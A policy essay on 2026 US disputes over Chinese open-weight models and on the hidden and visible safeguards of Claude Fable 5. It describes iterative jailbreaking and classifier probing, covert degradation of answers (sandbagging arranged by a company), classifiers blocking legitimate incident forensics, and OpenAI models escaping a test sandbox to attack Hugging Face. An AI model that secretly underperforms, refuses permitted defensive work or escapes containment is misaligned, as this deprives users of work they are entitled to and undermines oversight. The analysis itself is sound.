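Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which obliges American companies to get a licence before supplying a listed firm. The White House considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials worried about innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials later left, and K3 revived interest in restrictions.

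David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI from outside, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies", a phrase that could cover almost anyone, brought officials a proposal to ban open models every three to five months. The New York Times later reported, from interviews with more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry, that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the report and notes that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

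On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5 on an industrial scale. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

The timing makes the simplest form of the accusation about Fable hard to believe. Because of the June export order, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 came out. But distillation can happen late in training, and a developer could also have learned from older Claude models. In late November, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (*US chip curbs, distillation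 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). If the source is right, Moonshot depends on distillation to some extent, but this doesn't prove that K3 copied Fable.

Competition from K3 on price explains the sudden urgency over the model better than its danger does. In the joint British and American test of its hacking skills, K3 completed no full exploits, while leading American models did so on 20 of 41 tasks, The Decoder reported. K3 could still attack small, weakly defended company networks if given initial access, and officials may have been more worried about the next model than this one.

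### What the letter asked for and conceded

On 24 July, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter to American policymakers. The letter asks them to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks them not to confuse ordinary distillation, which many developers use to improve and test models, with misappropriation. It recommends "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for cases where somebody unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

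The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms. It does not say when a restriction would stop being premature, or what a developer should do if a test showed that its next open model could help somebody cause a disaster.

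OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names to the letter over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. By 28 July it had 77 signatories, PPC Land reported. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that had not signed.

OpenAI's signature was less of a reversal than it looked. A few days earlier, its spokesperson had told Axios that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness", but that the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models. The letter did not require OpenAI to explain how open models would fit into this framework, and according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, the company had not done so.

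### What Anthropic asked for

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. This denial can be true even if the New York Times is right, because a company could press for sanctions on Moonshot or Alibaba without wanting to ban all open-weight models.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. For this purpose he considers it irrelevant whether the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret for the army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and here he thinks open weights may add to the risk. He made three demands:

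- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** The government should deter foreign companies from extracting the abilities of American models on a large scale. Amodei argues that distillation uses much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly escape the chip controls.
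- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The letter and the statement both oppose a general ban and accept targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. They disagree about whether open weights make it easier to build safeguards and defend against attacks, and about how much evidence a government should need before it intervenes. The letter argues that a government should wait for demonstrated harms, whereas Amodei wants tests to identify the danger before harm occurs.

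### What the government did

The government did not ban Chinese open-weight models. According to the New York Times report, senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a rule stopping American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After Silicon Valley objected, they turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House completed a voluntary system for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the document describing the system, which explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

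The letter may be only partly responsible. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June, before K3 existed, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not listed any of the Chinese open-weight developers over distillation.

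A ban would also have faced legal problems. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that an Entity List designation restricts what Americans supply to the listed company but does not stop them from downloading a file it has published. The emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

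Congress considered narrower measures. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill contained a similar rule for the Defense Department that would also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. Such rules could lead American companies that want federal customers to avoid Chinese models altogether. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model, according to PBS.

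The strongest action, a Commerce Department rule on advanced chips, came on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because the United States would not let them import the hardware. The rule requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power above roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Guidance issued on 1 December gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

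The rule resembles what Amodei asked for, but this does not show he caused it. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, thought a controversy about Nvidia's chief executive had prompted the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

A decision in Beijing could also deprive American users of Chinese models. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed controls on exporting advanced AI technology. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists thresholds that include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters (weights) and a place among the world's ten best models. The controls would not cover access through websites and APIs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that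 exporting a model is harder to define than exporting a metal ingot. Exporters must register in the meantime.

### Whether Anthropic's demands amount to restriction by other means

Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, argued that Anthropic opposed a ban on open models while asking the government to prohibit the conditions that make good ones possible. This objection is stronger against some of Anthropic's demands than others.

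Techdirt partly exempted Amodei's demand for chip controls, because the policy is older than the dispute and is not aimed at a business model. But chip controls may restrict open models more than any of his other demands. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. If it loses all of them, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027. If Washington had merely stopped American businesses from using K3, Moonshot would have lost customers but could still have trained and published K4 on schedule.

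Techdirt's charge is right about the effect of chip controls on Chinese open models, but less persuasive about the purpose of the controls. They would restrict Moonshot just as much if it kept its weights secret, and they do not restrict American and European open developers. They also directly address Amodei's main fear, whatever their effect on Anthropic's sales.

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that Anthropic sells models to the American government, so Anthropic's complaint is about the wrong state having the capability. The firm says this complaint may be correct as policy but is not a safety argument. That seems too strict, because a government that uses AI to repress its people is misusing it. But Anthropic's argument does depend on a judgement about which governments to trust, and testing a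 model cannot settle that.

The controls may also stop working. Stout cites research finding that a 2007 American export rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted technology in the short term but led the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

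Techdirt's objection is stronger on distillation. If mandatory tests can find dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a separate crackdown on distillation seems to protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals without improving safety. Anthropic's complaint is also awkward because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its own training data.

The reply is that no such tests bind Chinese developers. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so until China agrees to it, slowing distillation might delay a dangerous model that no American regulator could test. This is a real safety benefit, but the approach is clumsy because it targets a foreign company that distils Claude to make a better translation program as much as one that wants its hacking skills.

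The effect of any restriction also depends on how it defines distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials distinguished authorised or small-scale distillation, which they consider normal, from covert extraction through fraudulent accounts. A rule that kept to this distinction would not affect most open developers. Advocates of open models worry that developers who built their models independently might also be accused of theft, especially if officials need not publish their evidence.

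Stout argues that the owner of an API should deal with copycats, because it can see account creation, payments and suspicious question patterns long before a regulator can. If the government punished copycats instead, laboratories would have less reason to improve their own security. In the autumn Anthropic introduced a detection system and made it harder to extract its models' reasoning. According to Zhou, the company said that these measures had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. Those are Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that it could do a great deal without a new law.

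Anthropic had also warned that one company's defences would push the copying toward less protected services. The report that Moonshot moved on to Google's and Meta's models supports this. But such displacement is at least as strong an argument for sharing information among American companies, or for common security standards, as it is for sanctions.

Techdirt accepts that testing matters but warns that mandatory testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei's exemption for less capable models addresses much of this concern. Mishcon de Reya calls a capability threshold the right structure but says AI laboratories should not set it alone.

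Neither Techdirt nor Amodei discusses how the same rule could permit a closed model and block an equally capable open one. Suppose Heron and an open-weight rival are equally good at designing pathogens. Heron's developer could pass the test by showing that its classifiers block dangerous requests. The open developer could not, because users can run the model without classifiers, so a regulator would have to judge what an attacker could do with the weights alone.

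This difference is justified when the danger is serious, because the open model would be riskier. But a rule covering "open and closed" models equally can still restrict open ones much more as capabilities grow. How much more depends on what happens to a model that fails, which the July statement leaves unclear. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* says that the company has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. The FAA can ground aircraft, and a regulator with similar power could block a model's release. Anthropic should say whether an open developer could publish after a bad result, and who would hear its appeal.

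### What each party stood to gain

The table includes several of the letter's signatories whose main business is not selling models.

| Party | Stated position | Commercial interest | Position against that interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No general ban; chip controls, action on distillation, mandatory tests | Sells closed models that cheap open ones undercut | Opposes a ban that it says would protect it; wants tests that would cover its own models |
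| OpenAI | Signed the letter; wants a national framework | Mostly sells closed models | Signing the letter, at little cost |
| Google | Signed the letter | Sells closed models, but also cloud services | Signing the letter, at little cost |
| Nvidia and Dell | Signed the letter | Sell chips and servers to people who run their own models | None evident |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed the letter | Rent out computers that can run open models | None evident |
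| Box, ServiceNow and Replit | Signed the letter | Sell applications, which cost less to run on cheap models | None evident |
| Meta, Mistral and Reflection | Signed the letter | Publish weights and want others to build on them | None evident |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed the letter | Invest in start-ups that need affordable models | None evident |
| Moonshot | Denies that distillation explains K3 | Uses open weights to attract users, and sells access to K3 | Publishing weights lets other firms host its model |

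The first 25 signatories fit the commercial-interest theory almost perfectly. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and every model developer among them already published weights (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). Nvidia gains from open models because companies can run them on their own machines or with small cloud firms. Unlike Google and Amazon, these companies and cloud firms do not design their own AI chips, so they are likely to buy Nvidia's. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models.

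A columnist in Fortune (2026) did not believe the moral language used by either side. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

Self-interest does not as easily explain why OpenAI and Google signed the letter, because a restriction on Chinese open models would probably have helped both of them. But signing committed them to nothing, and refusing had become embarrassing. A position is better evidence of sincerity when its holder stands to lose by it. Anthropic lost government business after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and its testing proposal could delay its own releases. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for a stated principle, though they do not prove that its views on distillation are disinterested.

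The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. Anthropic objected to the June order on the grounds that other models could already do what Fable 5 did, which is close to the letter's case against restricting open models. Amodei partly answers the charge by applying similar reasoning to a ban on Chinese models. Selling access to a model is also different from publishing its weights.

Nvidia would profit if more defenders used open models, and Anthropic would profit if the government distrusted those models. These interests are a reason to check both companies' arguments independently, but they don't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

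A source's interest in the dispute matters more when outsiders cannot check its evidence. Anyone can confirm that users can remove an open model's refusals, so it hardly matters who says it. Anthropic's interest matters much more to its September report of nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, because outsiders cannot see the accounts or judge how the company classified them. Interested parties also choose which facts to mention, which may explain what both the letter and Amodei's statement leave out.

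In October the Manhattan Institute suggested that laboratories should get the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security only if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A company that mainly wanted to stop attackers should find this easier to accept than one that mainly wanted to stop competitors. But even a company mainly concerned about attackers might refuse for a legitimate reason, such as doubting that the evaluations were good enough.

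### Whether safety organisations wanted restrictions

Most safety advocates have no model to sell, so commercial interest cannot explain their views in the same way, although funding and friendships might influence them. Some supporters of open weights suspected them of being behind the push for a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to the AI safety community, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had remained "quietly neutral". He knew of none that made opposing open weights a centrepiece of its work. He wrote that a few had proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but that they treated this as collateral damage.

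Alexander admitted that he might have missed some organisations and invited corrections. His claim looks weaker over a longer period. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI addressed openness directly, arguing that some highly capable models might be too risky to open-source. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a model bill that would have required federal permits for the most advanced systems, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that might have discouraged Meta from publishing its best models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would also stop open versions.

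Apart from the work by Seger and colleagues, these proposals restrict models based on their capabilities and affect open models incidentally, as Alexander said. None of them called for Washington to ban Chinese models in July 2026. But a few examples cannot show what most organisations did, and an organisation that stayed silent in July may still support a law that would make frontier open models impossible. Supporters of open weights therefore have some reason to keep watching safety organisations, even if those organisations had nothing to do with the proposed ban.

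Alexander's neutrality is partly tactical. He doubts that open weights can last but thinks a campaign against them would fail and use up political goodwill. He expects dangerous AI to cause a small disaster before a large one, and thinks governments would act quickly after the small one. This is plausible for hacking, but he concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small disaster might not come first.

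## Whether safeguards protect the public or control users

Most people use closed models, so the restrictions they meet come from a company and not from a legislature. The same filter can block an attacker or a competitor. Five questions help to work out whether a safeguard mostly protects the public or mostly serves its sponsor:

1. Does the safeguard name a harm?
2. Is there evidence that it reduces that harm?
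3. Can the people it affects see it?
4. Does its sponsor accept comparable limits?
5. Can an outsider review it or appeal against it?

The five questions mainly show what a developer needs to explain, and the answers do not add up to a score. A hidden measure can be legitimate. For example, a bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering is usually forbidden to tell him, because he would move the money. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses needs materials that nobody should sell to the public, so its limits have to differ from everyone else's. Evidence is hard to get for disasters that have never happened, since nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. A safeguard could also do well on all five questions and still be a bad idea because it blocks too much useful work.

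### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. It disclosed another restriction only in the model's 319-page system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks. This restriction covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers.

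Users would not see this restriction at work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the original passage. Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals, or fine-tuning only a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

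Those percentages are low partly because few customers build frontier models. At 0.03%, the limits would affect 300 out of a million requests. If only 600 of the million concerned frontier AI development, that would be half of them. According to robotwave in *AI Waves 13*, the founders of Nous Research, which develops open models, objected that the tiny group Anthropic was blocking might include the people who matter most to progress.

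Anthropic gave two reasons for the limits. It feared speeding up other developers whose models would be as risky as its own but might have worse safeguards, although it admitted it was unsure how serious this danger was. It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, against the people most willing to break that rule.

These reasons would justify different rules. If Anthropic only wanted to avoid helping careless developers, it could exempt a rival with safeguards as good as its own, or a university with no plans to release a powerful model, whereas limits meant only to protect its business would cover all competitors, however careful. The limits, as Anthropic described them, made no exception for careful developers, which fits the commercial reason better. Another part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put them under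 the heading "competitive use safeguards".

On the other hand, a company can hardly tell a careful laboratory from a careless one by its requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later said its main target was foreign adversaries, who can ignore terms of service and open new accounts after a ban. He thinks both reasons are legitimate and that Anthropic may have acted partly on each.

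There was little evidence that the limits would reduce any harm. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, was not close to replacing its own researchers and had not doubled the pace of its work over a sustained period. Mowshowitz saw a tension in treating the model as too weak to count as dangerous under Anthropic's policy on automated research but strong enough to keep from rivals. Both judgements could be right, since a model that saves a rival's engineers an hour a day might worry Anthropic without doubling anyone's speed. But the passage on the limits did not include an estimate of how much they would slow a rival down, and a rival could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

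### The argument for secrecy

An attacker who can see that a classifier has flagged his request can reword it and try again until something gets through. Britain's AI Security Institute has published an automated version of this method, called boundary-point jailbreaking, which uses the result of each attempt to guide the next. If the model returns a slightly worse answer instead of blocking the request, the attacker cannot easily tell whether his last attempt worked.

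Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic told developers that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard at fewer requests and so release the model sooner, with very few false positives. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning and adds that once attackers can see where the boundary lies, the developer has to block many more of the requests that resemble dangerous ones.

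*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the question of why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic did not use it against hacking and biological weapons, which seem more urgent. It imagines a model that pretends to search for security flaws but reports only trivial ones, so an attacker concludes there is nothing else to find. But a defender checking her own software would conclude the same thing and leave it unprotected.

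AI researchers faced a similar problem with Fable. According to robotwave, the research platform alphaXiv pointed out that a researcher who receives a silently weakened answer cannot tell whether an experiment failed because of the idea, its execution, or the model's supplier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics also worried about academic benchmarking, because a university that tested Fable on AI research tasks might have published a score for the weakened version without knowing it.

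Safety researchers had particular reason to object, since they study how companies train models and often use the same tools as the people building them. The essay on the silent safeguards reports that almost none of its author's friends in safety research could tell whether the limits would affect them, so they hesitated to use Fable. It also argues that users' complaints about mistakes had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. Hidden limits would have ended those complaints, and Anthropic could have widened the limits later without outsiders noticing.

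These researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model secretly underperforms. They usually imagine a model doing this for its own reasons, but here a company arranged it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". He accepted the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent, and well within Anthropic's rights. He described the hidden limits as a tactic for entrenching Anthropic's market position.

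Jeremy Howard, who argues for open weights because of the danger of concentrated power, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic therefore did not accept comparable limits itself. It would say that its safeguards are better than its rivals', but it was judging its own case. Mowshowitz replies that any business may refuse to help customers build a competing product. That is a fair defence of a commercial restriction, but Anthropic presented this one mainly as a safety measure, which made the safety reason look like a pretext even to people who might otherwise have believed it.

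Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic seems to have overlooked the risk that people who come to think companies use safety as a cover for business may ignore the next warning about a model that really is dangerous.

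Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses what else a company could do by the same method. It could train a model to be impartial and then use a classifier to change its answers about one political party, or for one person. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, and a government could pressure the company to do it. The hidden limits plausibly went against the "constitution" Anthropic publishes to describe how it wants Claude to behave, under which Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic did disclose the limits, though not very prominently, but another company might not.

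Forethought, a research organisation, wants AI companies to promise not to alter answers secretly, and to apply their published standards to the whole system that users interact with, not just the trained model. An employee who discovered a breach would then have a clear reason to blow the whistle. An honest company would lose little by making these promises, though outsiders would need some way to check them.

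### What the change cost

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8. API customers would see a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have Opus answer instead.

The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result, and some users soon reported them. A reader of the essay on the silent safeguards said that Fable had downgraded him while he was looking for errors in the mathematics of a machine-learning paper. Another researcher reported that a question about an obscure paper from 2012 had set off the classifier. These reports are anecdotal, and neither person could be sure which classifier was responsible, but a broader filter would be expected to make such mistakes.

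Mowshowitz thinks the change was still worth making. If the visible limits affected ten times as many requests as the hidden ones, that would be 0.3% of traffic, and the users would still get an answer from a good model. He thinks this would be far less disruptive than people suspecting sabotage in 3% of their requests. He made up the 3%, but the reasoning is sound, because a hidden limit can damage trust even among people whose requests it never affects.

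In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, the same critic, Lambert, says he can now test Fable in his own work and know when Anthropic is restricting him. He still wants a programme that would give academics and people at nonprofits access without the limits. The change made the restriction visible, but Anthropic kept it for the same two reasons, continued to exempt itself, and offered researchers no obvious way to appeal.

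### The analysis that commercial models blocked

A month later, safeguards against hacking hindered the response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and passwords. Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

The investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, which the commercial models blocked, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and they avoided sending the attacker's data and any stolen passwords to another company.

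Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says a later report identified them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, Fable's usual fallback of passing a request to Opus would not have helped. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier to Fable at the start of July, which may have made blocking more likely, though there is no evidence that the old one would have allowed the investigators' requests.

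On 21 July OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models had carried out the attack while the company was testing their hacking abilities. It had switched off the classifiers it normally uses to prevent such behaviour. The safeguards on commercial models had therefore hindered the victim without stopping the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, worries that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe, and partly blames the government's threat of export controls. When he asked Fable to proofread his article, his request was passed to a weaker model.

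A safeguard against hacking does well on some of the five questions. It is meant to prevent a serious harm, and Hugging Face could see that the models were blocking it. There is also good evidence that Fable's classifiers are hard to get past. Outsiders invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of using the model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. In another outside test, Fable complied with none of the harmful single requests, even when the testers used 30 publicly known tricks. Britain's AI Security Institute had more success. According to Mowshowitz, it needed a few hours to get help with a single offensive hacking request and two days to extend this to longer tasks.

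But these tests measure how hard it is to misuse Fable, and a criminal who finds Fable too difficult can use something else. To show that the classifiers reduce attacks, Anthropic would need evidence that the alternatives are substantially worse for the attacker. They probably are for the most advanced hacking, where the best closed models are still ahead of open ones. They are much less likely to be worse for reading attack records, since GLM-5.2 did that well enough for Hugging Face.

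OpenAI's test shows why a developer cannot always accept the same limits as its customers. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do at their worst, and it could not find out with the classifiers on. It needed another protection and relied on an isolated network, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI later tightened its internal controls, which slowed its research somewhat. A limit comparable to the one on customers would have been a reliable way to contain the models, which OpenAI did not have.

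Hugging Face gave the providers feedback after the incident, but a company under attack cannot wait for a provider to adjust a classifier in response to an appeal. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders only after the attack.

### What people concluded from it

Hugging Face advised security teams to have a capable model they can run themselves, tested and ready before anything goes wrong, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. Mari DeGrazia, a computer forensics instructor, gives similar advice in *When Frontier Models Say No*. She says companies design their restrictions for the average user, who does not spend the day reading malicious code. She teaches a course on running models locally, so she has something to gain from this view, but she also recommends commercial tools where they work better.

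Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, considers leading commercial models dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may refuse to examine the evidence or flag the investigator's account. Open models let his staff work without asking permission. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his point about permission is hard to dispute after what happened to his company.

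David Sacks, the White House's outside adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. His argument works for log analysis, where the safeguard delayed the defenders and would hardly have hindered an attacker with a copy of GLM-5.2. But it doesn't justify removing every cyber safeguard, because the leading American models completed attacks in the British and American tests that Kimi K3 could not. Sacks's rule would also need regular revision as open models catch up on more tasks.

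Andrew Ng used the incident to repeat the accusation of regulatory capture. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he agrees that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but claims that a meaningful part of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear and win favourable regulation. The blocked analysis is poor evidence for this. A clumsy classifier is a better explanation, because the block embarrassed the provider and drove a customer to a free Chinese competitor, which a company trying to control the market would not want.

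### Why good classifiers make so many mistakes

Because malicious requests are rare, a very accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
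| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier makes the right decision about 99% of the time, but only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests, or about 9%, are malicious. Someone who looked only at the blocked users would find that most had done nothing wrong, and might reasonably suspect that the safeguard was there to control users.

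Heron's developer could loosen the classifier. Suppose it then wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless requests but caught 80% of the malicious ones. It would flag 1,799 requests, about 44% of them malicious, and harmless users would have far less to complain about. But it would miss 200 malicious requests instead of 50. That is a good tradeoff for insults or spam, but it might be a terrible one for instructions that could help start a pandemic. The developer cannot decide by statistics alone, because it also has to weigh the damage from a missed request against the harm from a mistaken block.

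The average also doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless requests come from security teams, and the stricter classifier flags 40% of them, or 8,000. The total would still be 9,990 mistakes if it flagged only 1,990 of the other 979,000 harmless requests, about 0.2%. Most customers would hardly notice the safeguard, while the security teams would find Heron close to useless.

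Something like this seems to have happened with Fable. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines correct blocks with false positives, and a programmer can learn little from it about the effect on her own work. Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks on which Anthropic tested the model, is a better guide for her. Fable's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of the attempts and passed them to Opus 4.8, although these were set exercises and nobody was attacking anything. Fable scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, so passing tasks to Opus lowered the score less than refusing them would have.

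On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its machine-readable version, Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work. The restrictions on biology were more severe. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the question worked normally a day or so later. Anthropic had openly chosen to release the model sooner with overly broad safeguards and narrow them afterwards. This gave customers a better model for most purposes but restricted biologists disproportionately.

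Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past Heron's classifier, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of blocked requests should make the developer suspicious, which is one reason to look at a customer's behaviour over time and not just at single requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. It promises to log its staff's access to the data and not to train models on it. Some customers may still mind the data retention more than an occasional refusal, especially if they handle other people's confidential information.

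### Giving some users more than others

Knowing who the users are can reduce these mistakes. Among carefully checked security teams, perhaps only 10 requests in a million would be malicious. Heron's stricter classifier would raise over 1,000 false alarms for every correct one if it were applied to these teams. Relaxing the classifier for them makes more sense, which is the idea behind tiered access.

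Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by offering Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. In June it let all of them upgrade to Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. The system card describes the members as vetted partners that defend critical global software infrastructure. This shows the kind of member Anthropic had in mind, but a small security firm could not tell from it whether it would qualify. Anthropic also said it would expand access in consultation with US government officials.

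Anthropic planned a broader programme with a more systematic way for cybersecurity organisations to apply. It planned another for biology, starting with a small number of researchers from different kinds of life science organisation. They would get Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards kept. This is sensible because biology researchers do not usually need help with hacking. Anthropic kept the two levels for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September, according to their *System Card* (2026).

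Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, so it is not simply using the tiers to sell the better version at a higher price. Access to Mythos could still be commercially valuable. If two security firms compete for the same client and only one can use Mythos, that firm may find flaws the other misses. The advantage would matter most where the excluded firm is small and has no other way to catch up.

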